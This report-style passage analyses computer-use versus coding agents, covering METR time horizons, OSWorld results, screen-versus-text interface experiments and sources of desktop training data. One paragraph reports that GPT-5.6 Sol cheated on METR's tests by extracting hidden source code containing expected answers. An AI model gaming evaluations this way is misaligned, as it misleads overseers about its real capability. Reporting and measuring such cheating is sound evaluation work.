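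The human times are not quite comparable either. METR timed experienced professionals on its software tasks, while the OSWorld times came from students who often didn't know the programs. Skilled users would probably finish the OSWorld tasks faster, which would shorten the computer-use horizons and widen the gap. METR also corrected the OSWorld times for human failures but not its own software times, which again makes the gap look smaller. However, METR says its software times are probably too long for people who already know the project, and this makes coding agents look better.

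Even an accurate factor of 50 might overstate the difference in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 models. It estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In 2025 the horizon was about 2 minutes for computer use and about 100 minutes for software, so the gap between them included this whole range. If desktop tasks follow the same pattern, computer-use agents were less far behind than the ratio implies.

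The time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a computer-use agent. *OS-Omni* (2026), the paper on the cross-platform benchmark of that name, notes that people cope easily with pop-up dialogs and small layout changes but can be slow at repetitive data entry. Agents can be efficient at simple, clearly specified screen work and still fail when they have to confirm that a file was saved.

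### Longer tasks since 2025

OSWorld 2.0 provides success rates for desktop tasks of different lengths, which METR lacked in 2025. Two annotators estimated how long a skilled user would need for each workflow, and *OSWORLD 2.0* reports strict completion rates for five groups of workflows, sorted by estimated time. The breakdown leaves out Claude Opus 4.8, the best model overall at the benchmark's launch.

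| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 min | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 min | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 min | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 min | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 min | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Success falls with length, but the groups are too small to measure the slope. GPT-5.5 completed six tasks in the first group and four in the third, where tasks take people very roughly four times as long. A $\beta$ of 0.6 would predict about two successes in the third group, and the difference between two and four could easily be chance. The zeros in the last row could also be chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 17 tasks about two times in five.

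Under strict scoring, no model reached 50% even on the shortest tasks, so the 50% horizon is too short for these tasks to measure. Length was also a poor predictor of how hard the shorter tasks were for agents. Judging by average partial scores, agents found only 11.1% of the tasks that take people less than 30 minutes easy and 44.4% hard. These shares are rough because at most 25 tasks are that short. *OSWORLD 2.0* attributes the mismatch to demands such as closing a moving pop-up or checking an edited video, which are quick for people but difficult for an agent that sees only occasional screenshots. It concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partially to computer use.

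Software horizons have meanwhile grown too long for METR's tests to measure reliably. The January 2026 revision gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729, compared with 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, records a correction to the calculations in March. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

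Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of the horizon depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness.

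METR's software tasks are also tidier than most paid work. In November 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT reported OpenAI's figures for its research staff in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to these percentages gives a horizon of a little over two hours, far below 16 hours. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, so the figures don't measure the models alone. Still, they show that a software horizon depends heavily on which tasks are used.

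### Why there is no matching figure for late 2026

Applying METR's 2025 method to the newest scores would give only an unreliable estimate. If every task took 2 minutes and $\beta$ were 0.6, Claude Fable 5's 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified would imply a computer-use horizon of about 16 minutes. That is about 60 times shorter than a software horizon of 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable range. The gap was similar in 2025, so by this estimate it would have persisted even though the benchmark scores had nearly converged.

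The result depends almost entirely on the assumed slope, which hardly mattered at a score of 40%:

| Assumed $\beta$ | Horizon at 86% success on 2-minute tasks | Ratio to 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 minutes | 7 |
| 0.6 | 16 minutes | 59 |
| 1.0 | 7 minutes | 136 |

OSWorld 2.0 can't show which row is closest, because its scoring is stricter than the original OSWorld's simpler checks. Combining results from the two benchmarks would mix the effect of longer tasks with the effect of stricter scoring.

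METR's newest work on software, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), updated its earlier measurements in November with a focus on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on those that required judgment, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A better software estimate would still need a computer-use estimate to go with it, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), also from November, still cited the 2025 ratio of 40 to 100.

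A direct comparison would need results for individual desktop tasks lasting from a few minutes to several hours, with human times and scoring rules that match those used for software tasks. In 2025, METR put task-level results for OSWorld and WebArena first on its list of possible follow-up experiments.

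## Experiments that swap screens for text

METR suspected that misplaced clicks held computer-use agents back on OSWorld, but benchmark scores alone couldn't show by how much. Experiments can test this more directly by replacing the screen with text while keeping the model or the tasks the same. In early experiments, text often doubled the success rate. By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 completed OSWorld's short tasks about equally often with either interface, though it took half as many steps with text.

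### How an agent presses a button

One OSWorld task asks the agent to install an extension in the code editor VS Code from the file `/home/user/test.vsix`. As Epoch AI points out, the agent can do this through the editor's menus or with one typed command. Through the menus, the first click works roughly like this:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and shrinks it if it is too large for the model.
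2. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and converts each patch into numbers that the language model can process alongside words.
3. The model decides which element it needs. In this case it is the Extensions icon in the sidebar, a drawing of four small squares without a label.
4. The model writes the icon's position as text, for example `click(24, 310)`. If the harness shrank the picture, it converts the coordinates back to the full-size screen.
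5. The harness moves the mouse to that point and clicks.
6. The harness takes a new screenshot, and the model judges from it whether the extensions panel opened.

The agent then repeats the cycle for a menu, a menu item and a file dialog. Steps 3 and 4 make up GUI grounding, and shrinking the picture makes both harder. If the harness reduces a 5120×2880 screen to 1280×720, a 32-pixel-wide icon becomes 8 pixels wide. A 5-pixel error in the model's answer becomes 20 pixels on the real screen, which is enough to miss the icon.

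In a terminal, the command `code --install-extension /home/user/test.vsix` does the whole job. The agent only has to copy the path from its instructions.

### How well models find their target

Grounding tests score one click at a time. The model receives a screenshot and a short instruction, and it succeeds if its click lands inside the box that marks the target. *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes two of these tests. ScreenSpot-V2 has 1,269 tasks, mostly on screenshots smaller than 2560×1440 pixels. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,555 tasks on much denser screens of up to 5120×2880 pixels, where many targets are tiny.

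The first scores on ScreenSpot-Pro were very low. *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists 2025 results of 0.8% for GPT-4o and 18.9% for OS-Atlas-7B, a small model built to find things on screens. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 72.7%, according to *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026). In an October comparison in *MHVF* (2026), the highest score is 87.9%, for GPT-5.5 with a method that crops the picture in stages to zoom in on the likely area. Scores are higher on ScreenSpot-V2, which has more ordinary screens, and *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 95.6%.

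Some early failures came from how the model received the screenshot. Among the methods *MHVF* compares, several use OS-Atlas-7B without retraining it, mostly by letting it look again at part of the screen. These methods raise its accuracy from 18.9% to between 31.0% and 49.7%. The rest of the improvement came from newer models, which developers also trained on labelled screenshots.

Icons are still harder to find than words. The model in *POINTS-GUI-G* found 88.7% of text targets in office programs but 62.3% of icons. In computer-aided design programs, it found 46.7% of text targets and 28.1% of icons. Icons also tend to be smaller, and these figures don't separate the effect of size from the effect of having no text. Results also vary a lot between tests. The method in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (November 2026) reached 75.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 44.7% on another grounding test, UI-Vision.

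A missed click need not ruin a task, because the agent can try again. If an agent hits its target with probability $g$, notices every miss and makes each attempt independently, it needs $1/g$ clicks on average. That is 5.3 clicks at 18.9% accuracy and 1.1 at 87.9%. The first OSWorld agents had only 15 steps for a whole task, so misses could easily have used up most of them. OSWorld's buttons are generally easier to hit than ScreenSpot-Pro's targets, but agents often repeat the same wrong click, so recovering from a miss takes more clicks than the formula suggests.

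### Describing the screen in words

When Xie and colleagues introduced OSWorld in 2024, they tested the same models with four kinds of input. Some agents saw a screenshot, some read the accessibility tree, and some received both. The fourth input, Set-of-Mark, was a screenshot with a numbered box around each element, so the model could choose a number instead of working out coordinates.

| Model | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Both | Set-of-Mark |
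|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (GPT-4V with pictures) | 5.26% | 12.24% | 12.17% | 11.77% |
| GPT-4o | 5.03% | 11.36% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.40% | 4.81% | 5.10% | 7.79% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.42% | not tested | 4.41% | 6.72% |

OSWorld's first record, 12.24%, therefore came from a model that saw no screenshot. Reading the accessibility tree more than doubled the success rates of OpenAI's models but did not help Gemini 1.5 Pro. The numbered boxes helped only some models. Xie and colleagues suspected that the boxes cluttered the image when a screen had hundreds of elements, such as spreadsheet cells. Accessibility trees have a similar problem, because their leaf nodes alone can take up tens of thousands of tokens.

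GPT-4 failed 88% of the tasks even with the tree, which gave it the position and size of each window element. As on WebArena, difficulty reading pixels can explain only part of the failure. GPT-4 was also a weak agent in general, since a related model did barely better on SWE-bench, where everything was text.

A smaller experiment in the same paper used 28 tasks on which an agent with numbered boxes did well, succeeding 50.79% of the time. The researchers then moved the windows, shrank them, or covered the screen with irrelevant programs. Success fell to as little as 15.04%, although the tasks had not changed. The agents could sometimes switch between windows but failed to maximise one that was too small to use, a problem that doesn't arise in a terminal because it has no windows to rearrange.

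The other experiment, run on only 10% of the tasks, varied how many earlier steps the agent could see. A longer history helped agents with numbered boxes but not agents with screenshots alone. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that models were worse at drawing context from pictures than from text.

### Programming with a mouse and keyboard

*OSWorld* compared agents that differed only in what they could see, while *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) also varied how agents could act. It tested computer-use agents in VS Code on 15 kinds of software work, including bug fixing, web design and theorem proving. Agents using only what they saw on screen, with a mouse and keyboard, scored 22.9% on average. The same agents scored 50.7% when they were also given two text tools, one for editing files and one for running shell commands. That often came close to the performance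 of mini-SWE-agent, which was designed specifically for software work.

Besides the new tools, the two settings differed in how often the agents received screenshots. The agents working by sight received one at every turn, while the agents with text tools received one only when they asked for it and so had fewer images in their context window.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) reported an even larger gain in the first version of the paper and broke it down by type of work. The figures below are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested at the time, with a limit of 20 steps per task.

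| Type of work | Mouse and keyboard | With file editing and shell |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing code | 10.0% | 55.1% |
| Writing code from images | 8.2% | 52.1% |
| Specialised work, such as security puzzles and proofs | 5% | 43.3% |
| Configuring and using the editor | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Average | 10.2% | 46.8% |

The most informative row is writing code from images, where the agent has to look at a picture of a web page or a chart and write a program that reproduces it. Text tools don't remove the need to see the picture, yet they raised the score from 8.2% to 52.1%. The main obstacle was therefore getting the code into the file through the editor, not understanding the picture. Agents indented lines wrongly, typed into the search bar instead of the file, and overlooked the wavy underlines that mark errors. One agent, trying to set the line width to 50 characters, typed "50" into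 the settings search box.

In the row for configuring and using the editor, by contrast, text tools brought no gain. These tasks covered changing settings, finding slow code and restructuring programs with the editor's own functions, and some took only four or five steps. On one of them, renaming a symbol throughout a program, the agent scored zero when left to find its own method and 50% when told to use the editor's renaming function. It clicked accurately enough for half of the tasks, so the problem there was that it hadn't known or hadn't thought to use the right procedure. The row has only about 40 tasks, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

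The capability ladder predicts that giving screen agents a text interface would close most of the gap between them and coding agents, and on these software tasks it mostly did. But models had the most training in software, so the result doesn't show that the same agents could have done accounting or office work equally well through a text interface.

### Coding agents on desktop tasks

The reverse experiment gives ordinary desktop tasks to coding agents. How well they do depends partly on how many of the tasks need a screen. Epoch AI estimates that 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. One of its researchers sorted every task, and another checked a random sample. The 15% includes tasks that explicitly mention the command line, such as one where a user wants to use it to close a frozen word processor. From these figures,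 one might expect a coding agent to complete a little under half of the benchmark.

Coding agents did better than that. In a May 2026 test, *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) placed Codex and Claude Code inside OSWorld-Verified's virtual machines and gave them the task instructions but no added screen controls. The table compares their results with those of the same models working as computer-use agents.

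| Model | Coding agent | Coding agent, after audit | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (in Codex) | 54.0% | 71.8% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (in Claude Code) | 49.9% | 68.5% | 78.0% |

The audit raised each coding agent's score by about 18 points, or roughly 65 of the 361 tasks. The agent had probably completed most of these by a route the checker wasn't designed to recognize. OSWorld's checkers often test for a particular state in a program, and a coding agent may produce the result the user wanted without putting the program into that state. The computer-use scores were not audited. An audit might have raised them too, so the remaining differences of 7 and 10 points may understate the gap.

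*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran a better-controlled version of this comparison, using GPT-5.5 for both agents and keeping the tasks, wording and scoring the same. One agent worked only from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. The other could not see the screen and worked only through commands and code, including a programming interface for controlling the browser. Another copy of GPT-5.5 replaced OSWorld's own checkers. It inspected the machine and decided whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted, and people then reviewed its decisions.

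| Application | Success, text | Success, screen | Steps, text | Steps, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editing) | 57.7% | 42.3% | 17.9 | 24.7 |
| LibreOffice Calc | 91.5% | 89.4% | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Chrome | 72.5% | 70.2% | 24.2 | 28.2 |
| Several applications | 79.2% | 83.7% | 16.4 | 42.3 |
| All tasks | 79.1% | 77.3% | 14.3 | 29.0 |

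Overall accuracy was nearly the same. Most differences between applications are too small to interpret; the 15-point lead in GIMP, for example, comes to about four tasks. It is still odd that an agent that couldn't see edited images at least as well. It presumably managed this because it could calculate the new pixels in code. The text agent needed only a third as many steps on spreadsheets, where one script can replace a long series of clicks.

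The results depend heavily on the scoring method. As a coding agent, GPT-5.5 scored 54.0% under OSWorld's own checkers and 79.1% under the judge that Li and colleagues used. The harnesses also differed, but the judge credited successes in office files that the original checkers had missed and rejected some image edits that they had wrongly accepted. Whether agents working through text do as well as those using the screen therefore depends on whether a user cares only about the finished file or also about the state of the open program.

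*OpenComputer* (2026) found a small advantage for the screen over the command line on 343 tasks, across 14 applications, that an agent could do through either interface. GPT-5.4 completed 75.2% of them through the screen and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0%, both ahead of Claude Code on the command line. Claude Code was much faster, averaging 141 seconds per task, compared with 288 for GPT-5.4 and 622 for Sonnet 4.6. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested coding agents on two Android phone benchmarks without any information from the display. They were competitive with the leading screen agents and took far fewer steps. Given these results, a high OSWorld score is only weak evidence of skill with a screen, unless the harness prevents the agent from using code.

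Some work needs both the command line and the screen. Li and colleagues designed the 114 tasks of WeaveBench so that neither interface would be enough alone. In one, the agent plays a desktop game to find a bug that shows up only on the screen and then corrects the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 35.1% of the tasks with both interfaces, 3.5% with the command line alone and 1.8% with the screen alone. The low scores for a single interface result from this design, so they don't measure how common such work is. But the agents limited to the screen also failed because their screenshots filled the model's context window, the amount of material it can process at once, before they could finish.

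### Not all text interfaces worked equally well

Terminals had always been text interfaces, so text alone wasn't enough to make coding agents work in 2024. SWE-agent's developers tested this by comparing a plain Linux shell with an interface they had designed for language models, with special commands for searching and editing files. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yu and Desell, 2026) reports that the purpose-built interface raised the score on SWE-bench by 10.7 percentage points. The model was the same and both interfaces were text-only, so this gain came entirely from the design of the tools.

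The advantage didn't last. Yu and Desell point out that mini-SWE-agent, a later program of about 100 lines that gives the model only a shell, scored above 74% on SWE-bench Verified. In their own experiment, they ran Claude Code and Codex with three sets of tools: the agent's normal set, the shell without the special file-editing tools, and a single tool for executing code, which meant that even a small file edit required a script. The agents worked on 100 SWE-bench problems and a separate set of computing tasks.

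Success rates differed by less than three percentage points between the tool sets, but costs differed more. On the computing tasks, Claude Code cost about 25% less with the single tool than with its cheapest alternative. On SWE-bench, Codex cost about 20% less with the single tool, partly because it combined several operations in each call. Claude Code cost about 14% more with the single tool on SWE-bench, but that difference could be due to chance.

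A carefully designed interface therefore seems to have compensated for weaknesses in 2024 models, such as a tendency to make invalid edits without noticing, and stronger models no longer needed it. OSWorld results changed similarly over the same period. The accessibility tree more than doubled GPT-4's success rate in 2024, while GPT-5.5 did about as well with pixels as with text in 2026. These comparisons involve different tasks and kinds of text, but both are consistent with interface design mattering less as models improve.

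### What changes along with the interface

Switching an agent from a screen to text changes how it perceives the software and also gives it scripts that replace many clicks, clearer error messages, and a way of working it has practiced far more than using office menus. *CLI-Anything* (2026) proposes giving other professional software command interfaces with similar advantages.

The 2024 accessibility-tree test comes closest to isolating perception, because the agents kept the same mouse and keyboard. *Programming with Pixels* changed nearly everything at once, so its 28-point gain can't be attributed entirely to the difficulty of seeing. The row in which text tools made no difference suggests that knowledge of procedures mattered too.

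*GUI vs. CLI* (2026) tries to exclude programming skill from the comparison. Agents on the screen may use only visible mouse and keyboard operations. Agents on the command line may use only ready-made commands for each application. They may not write programs that edit the files directly, which rules out the shortcut that made spreadsheets so quick in WeaveBench. These rules can't equalize how much practice agents have had with each interface, though, because choosing and typing commands is still much closer to coding agents' usual work.

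Familiarity can have a large effect even when the tools are the same. Li and colleagues gave several coding agents the same small set of screen controls and swapped the models between them. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 41.2% of WeaveBench in Anthropic's Claude Code and 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5 completed 35.1% in Codex and 14.9% in Claude Code. Each model could see the screen and run commands in both programs, but the programs differed in the format of their tools, their standing instructions and how their loops worked. Each model did better in its own developer's program by 20 to 28 points, about as large as the gain from adding text tools in *Programming with Pixels*.

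The models also tended to use text when they had a choice. In WeaveBench, GPT-5.5 took screenshots through a shell command 2.2 times as often as through the dedicated screenshot tool. It also moved the mouse and pressed keys through scripts 521 times. Such scripting also complicates the May 2026 test, because a coding agent without screen controls can still write code to operate the screen.

By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 failed short desktop tasks about as often without a screen as with one, so difficulty with the screen explained little of the remaining failure. Li and colleagues also attributed under 4% of the failures on their longer tasks to misreading the screen. The interface had been a much bigger obstacle in 2024 and 2025, but these experiments don't settle whether pixels are inherently harder for language models or whether the models had less practice with them. The improvement in grounding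 suggests much of the difficulty was fixable.

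## Training data: code repositories and desktop recordings

Language models were trained on much less screen use than code, because programmers publish their work in a form models can learn from and office workers rarely do. The shortage mattered, since in 2025 training on tens of thousands of recorded desktop tasks raised one open model's score on OSWorld-Verified from 5% to 45%. But those recordings cost little to make, and much larger collections taken from tutorial videos helped less.

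### What a code repository records

The Stack v2 is a public collection of code for training language models. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a training set of more than 900 billion tokens in 619 programming languages, drawn mainly from the Software Heritage archive. It includes about ten million shell scripts, which contain the kinds of commands a coding agent types.

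Lozhkov and colleagues kept only the latest version of each project's code, so those files show finished work. Other records show how programmers produced it. A commit stores a set of changes, usually with a message that explains them. An issue often begins with an error log and continues with other people's attempts to diagnose the fault. In a pull request, a programmer proposes a change, reviewers object to parts of it, and the programmer typically revises the code before anyone merges it. Training on a pull request can therefore expose a model to a mistake, the reason it was a mistake and the correction.

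These records are plentiful too. The training data for *StarCoder* (2023) included about 30.9 million issues and 7.7 million commits. *OctoPack* (2023) introduced nearly four terabytes of commits from 1.9 million repositories.

Repositories don't contain full trajectories. A commit omits the commands the programmer ran and any attempts they abandoned before saving, but it does contain the kind of text that a coding agent reads and writes. SWE-bench's problems also come from issues and their fixes, so they closely resemble this training data.

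### Why desktop work leaves so little behind

A saved spreadsheet contains values and formulas but not the clicks that produced them. Filling the blank cells in the earlier example took about twenty mouse and keyboard actions, none of which would appear in the file. Office programs generally keep a list of recent actions only so that the user can undo them. Programmers, by contrast, kept detailed records of code changes long before anyone trained a model on them, because several people often change the same code and need to trace where a fault came from.

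Companies also have little reason to publish recordings of their work. *OSWORLD 2.0* notes that real workflows often involve sensitive data and proprietary tools, so public material consists mostly of introductory tutorials and isolated problems. Researchers who wanted demonstrations therefore had to collect them. The table shows some of the main human-recorded datasets, with figures from *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) and *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin et al., 2026).

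| Dataset | Year | Kind of work | Tasks | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 2023 | Websites | 2,350 | 7.3 steps |
| AndroidControl | 2024 | Phone apps | 15,283 | 5.5 steps |
| AgentNet | 2025 | Windows, macOS and Ubuntu | 22,625 | 18.6 steps |
| VideoCUA | 2026 | 87 desktop programs | about 10,000 | about 20 seconds |

Mind2Web covers 137 websites, and AgentNet covers about 190 websites and more than 140 programs. The average task length for VideoCUA is its 55 hours of video divided by the number of tasks.

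Nayak and colleagues argue that computer-use agents lack the continuous video they need for training. They note that the largest earlier open dataset has two million screenshots, which would make less than 20 hours of video at 30 frames per second. That comparison exaggerates the shortage, because screenshots taken once per action cover far more work than the same number of consecutive video frames. They also leave the comparison of video and screenshots as training data to future experiments.

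### Paying people to record tasks

AgentNet is the best-documented attempt to buy demonstrations. Wang and colleagues built a tool that recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard while people worked on their own computers. Over six months, 634 part-time annotators, including students and crowdworkers, recorded tasks that they mostly chose themselves. Software then merged thousands of small mouse and keyboard events into actions such as clicks, typed text and shortcuts, and paired each action with a screenshot. For clicks, the software used a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, because a later one would have shown the pointer already on the target, and the model could have learned to click wherever the pointer was.

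Annotation cost about $20,000, or less than a dollar per task. The whole dataset cost about $32,000, including explanations that a language model wrote for each step.

Those explanations were important. When Wang and colleagues trained a model directly on 27,000 recordings, it completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe what each screen showed, what the last action had changed and why the next one made sense. Claude also flagged steps that the annotator had got wrong. The researchers did not train their own model to copy those steps, but used them to teach it to notice errors. With the added reasoning and some other changes to the training, a model trained on the same number of recordings completed 18.5% of the tasks.

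The recordings showed what people did but not their reasons, whereas programmers often explain theirs in commit messages and reviews. Supplying the missing reasons required a strong general model, so the same method would probably have worked less well in 2023.

Larger models gained more. OpenCUA-72B, the largest model Wang and colleagues trained, scored 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 5.0% for the model it was built on and 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 4's best result. They used only supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce examples, without reinforcement learning.

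Better pointing can't explain most of the improvement. OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B, a smaller model trained on the recordings, found 88.5% of the targets on ScreenSpot-V2, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which hadn't been trained on them, found 87.0%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was well ahead on the harder ScreenSpot-Pro, yet it completed only 3.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, compared with 23.1% for the smaller model. Some of this difference may come from Qwen2.5-VL-32B's unfamiliarity with the required action format, but much of it probably comes from the smaller model knowing better what to do next. This is evidence that early computer-use agents had trouble with planning as well as clicking.

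### Extracting actions from tutorial videos

Millions of people have posted videos that show how to use software. The cursor moves and text appears, but a video has no accompanying list of clicks and keystrokes. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, reconstructed this list with an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from the change it produces on the screen. Their system works in four stages:

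1. A filter finds segments in which a cursor is visible most of the time.
2. A detector marks when each click, scroll or other action begins and ends.
3. A second model works out the details, such as the position of the click or the text typed.
4. A language model writes a short reason for each action.

The system extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on these steps and then on human demonstrations. It scored 15.8% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 9.3% for the same model trained only on the demonstrations. The video-trained model also improved when it was allowed 50 steps instead of 20, while the other model's score didn't change. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the longer video trajectories, which average 39 steps.

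The extracted actions contained many errors. On test recordings, the detector found about 70% of all actions but only 8% of individual key presses. In a manual check of 500 actions from unfamiliar videos, the details were right in 66%. The method also still needs paid recordings, because the detector was trained on 154 hours of recordings made with the OpenCUA tool.

In *Video2GUI*, Xiong, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea on a much larger scale. They started with descriptions of 500 million YouTube videos, kept 4.16 million videos and used Gemini 3 Pro to extract 12.7 million trajectories. Training on these trajectories used about 200 billion tokens, more than a fifth the size of The Stack v2, although screenshot tokens and code tokens are hardly equivalent.

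Adding video training before the second stage, which used carefully selected public datasets, raised the model's OSWorld score from 10.4% to 12.3%, a gain of about seven tasks. Its score rose more on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, from 23.3% to 31.9%, and on ScreenSpot-Pro, from 49.3% to 56.9%. The second stage was still necessary, because with video training alone the model completed 6.0% of AndroidWorld tasks, fewer than before either stage.

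Xiong and colleagues used about 80 times as many steps as Lu and colleagues but gained less on desktop tasks. The comparison is loose because the two teams started from different models and used different data in the second stage, but it suggests that videos are better for teaching a model where things are on a screen than how to complete a job.

The company Standard Intelligence claims to have gone further. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes 11 million hours of screen recordings, labelled by a model trained on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings. The company says that computing power, rather than data, now limits progress. It offers demonstrations and internal tests as evidence, but no score on OSWorld or another public agent benchmark. In those tests, training on automatically labelled video produced better mouse control but worse typing than training on contractors'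 recordings.

### Having models generate demonstrations

A third way to address the shortage is to record an existing agent doing the work, and Nayak and colleagues describe two versions of this. AgentTrek has an agent follow written web tutorials on real sites. OS-Genesis lets an agent explore a program first, then writes an instruction that the recorded actions would have fulfilled.

OpenCUA-72B's training data included 8,000 trajectories that OpenAI's o3 generated with a grounding model. It scored ten points higher than the 32-billion-parameter version, which wasn't trained on them. The gain can't be attributed to the generated data alone, because the larger model also trained on more human recordings.

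Models are less reliable at inventing tasks. OSWORLD 2.0 reports that when a language model was asked for task ideas, it proposed unrealistic files and strung unrelated operations together. Some of its tasks would also have let an agent earn credit without doing the work, so OSWORLD 2.0 used the proposals only for inspiration. In training, a generated trajectory can also be wrong from start to finish, so developers need a way to tell successful attempts from failures.

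### How far more recordings help

Wang and colleagues also measured how scores change with the amount of data. A model trained on 7,000 Ubuntu tasks completed 9.8% of OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu. With 10,000 Ubuntu tasks and 17,000 from Windows and macOS, it completed 18.5%. If the score $S$ follows a power law in the number of recordings $N$, these two results give

$$S \propto N^{0.47},$$

so doubling the data would raise the score by about 39%. On that trend, getting from 18.5% to OSWorld's human reference of 72% would take about 480,000 recordings. They would cost roughly $700,000 at AgentNet's average price.

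Two results are far too few to establish a law, and the growth would have to slow as scores approached 100%. Lu and colleagues' results already show some slowing, since the first half of their video data added 4.0 points and the second half added 2.4. Still, the estimate makes it unlikely that a lack of money kept the large AI companies from collecting enough demonstrations of short desktop tasks.

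The OSWorld result also suggests that experience with one operating system helps on another, but it doesn't isolate that effect because the amount of Ubuntu data grew as well. Wang and colleagues therefore varied the two sources separately and averaged the scores over three benchmarks covering Ubuntu, Windows and macOS. Increasing the Ubuntu data from 3,000 to 10,000 tasks raised the average by 72%, while increasing the Windows and macOS data from 3,000 to 14,000 raised it by 125%. Each kind of data helped most on the systems it came from.

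Skill at operating a desktop partly carried over from Windows to Ubuntu, so it was neither fully general nor specific to one operating system. This result falls between the two explanations of why coding came first.

### Recording employees at work

In April 2026, Meta began recording its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and taking occasional screenshots. According to News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*, which relays a Reuters report, an internal memo said the company's models still struggled with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A spokesman said the models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. Shortcuts are also among the hardest actions to recover from video, because a key press may leave little trace on the screen.

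More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). On 23 June, Fadilpašić reported that Meta would pause the programme over security concerns, with no date for its return (2026, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*).

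News Ghana mentions January reports that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload presentations, spreadsheets and other real work from previous jobs. Such files give a model examples of finished work but don't show the steps that produced it.

### Was the shortage the main obstacle?

Single models passed OSWorld's human reference score in 2026, although no public set of human desktop recordings was close to the size of the code collections. Private sets may have grown a great deal. Standard Intelligence obtained 40,000 hours of recordings from contractors, about 18 times the labour behind AgentNet at its annotators' rate of ten tasks an hour. The leading developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much of their progress came from such recordings.

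Some of it probably came from other kinds of training. OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B completed 18.4% of OSWorld tasks on the first attempt, but it completed 39.2% at least once in 16 attempts. Imitation had taught the model to complete many tasks that it couldn't complete reliably. Rewarding the successful attempts is an obvious way to make them more frequent, and it doesn't require another human demonstration. The 2026 research cited in *CUA-Master* (2026) includes work on generating checkable tasks and using them for reinforcement learning.

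The jump from 5% to 45% is strong evidence that the scarcity of recordings mattered. The shortage is probably a large part of why computer-use agents were weak in 2024 and early 2025, but the low cost of AgentNet suggests that it lasted partly because few developers had tried to fix it. Once developers had a strong model to explain the recordings, a modest number of recordings greatly improved performance on short tasks.

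Long desktop tasks are harder to record. A typical OSWorld 2.0 workflow takes a skilled person about 16 times as long as AgentNet's annotators spent per task, and agents need more than ten times as many steps as AgentNet's demonstrations contain. Recording many such workflows would also require experts in each field and employers willing to share their files, whereas code repositories already contain the history of projects that took years.

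## Training by automatically checked results

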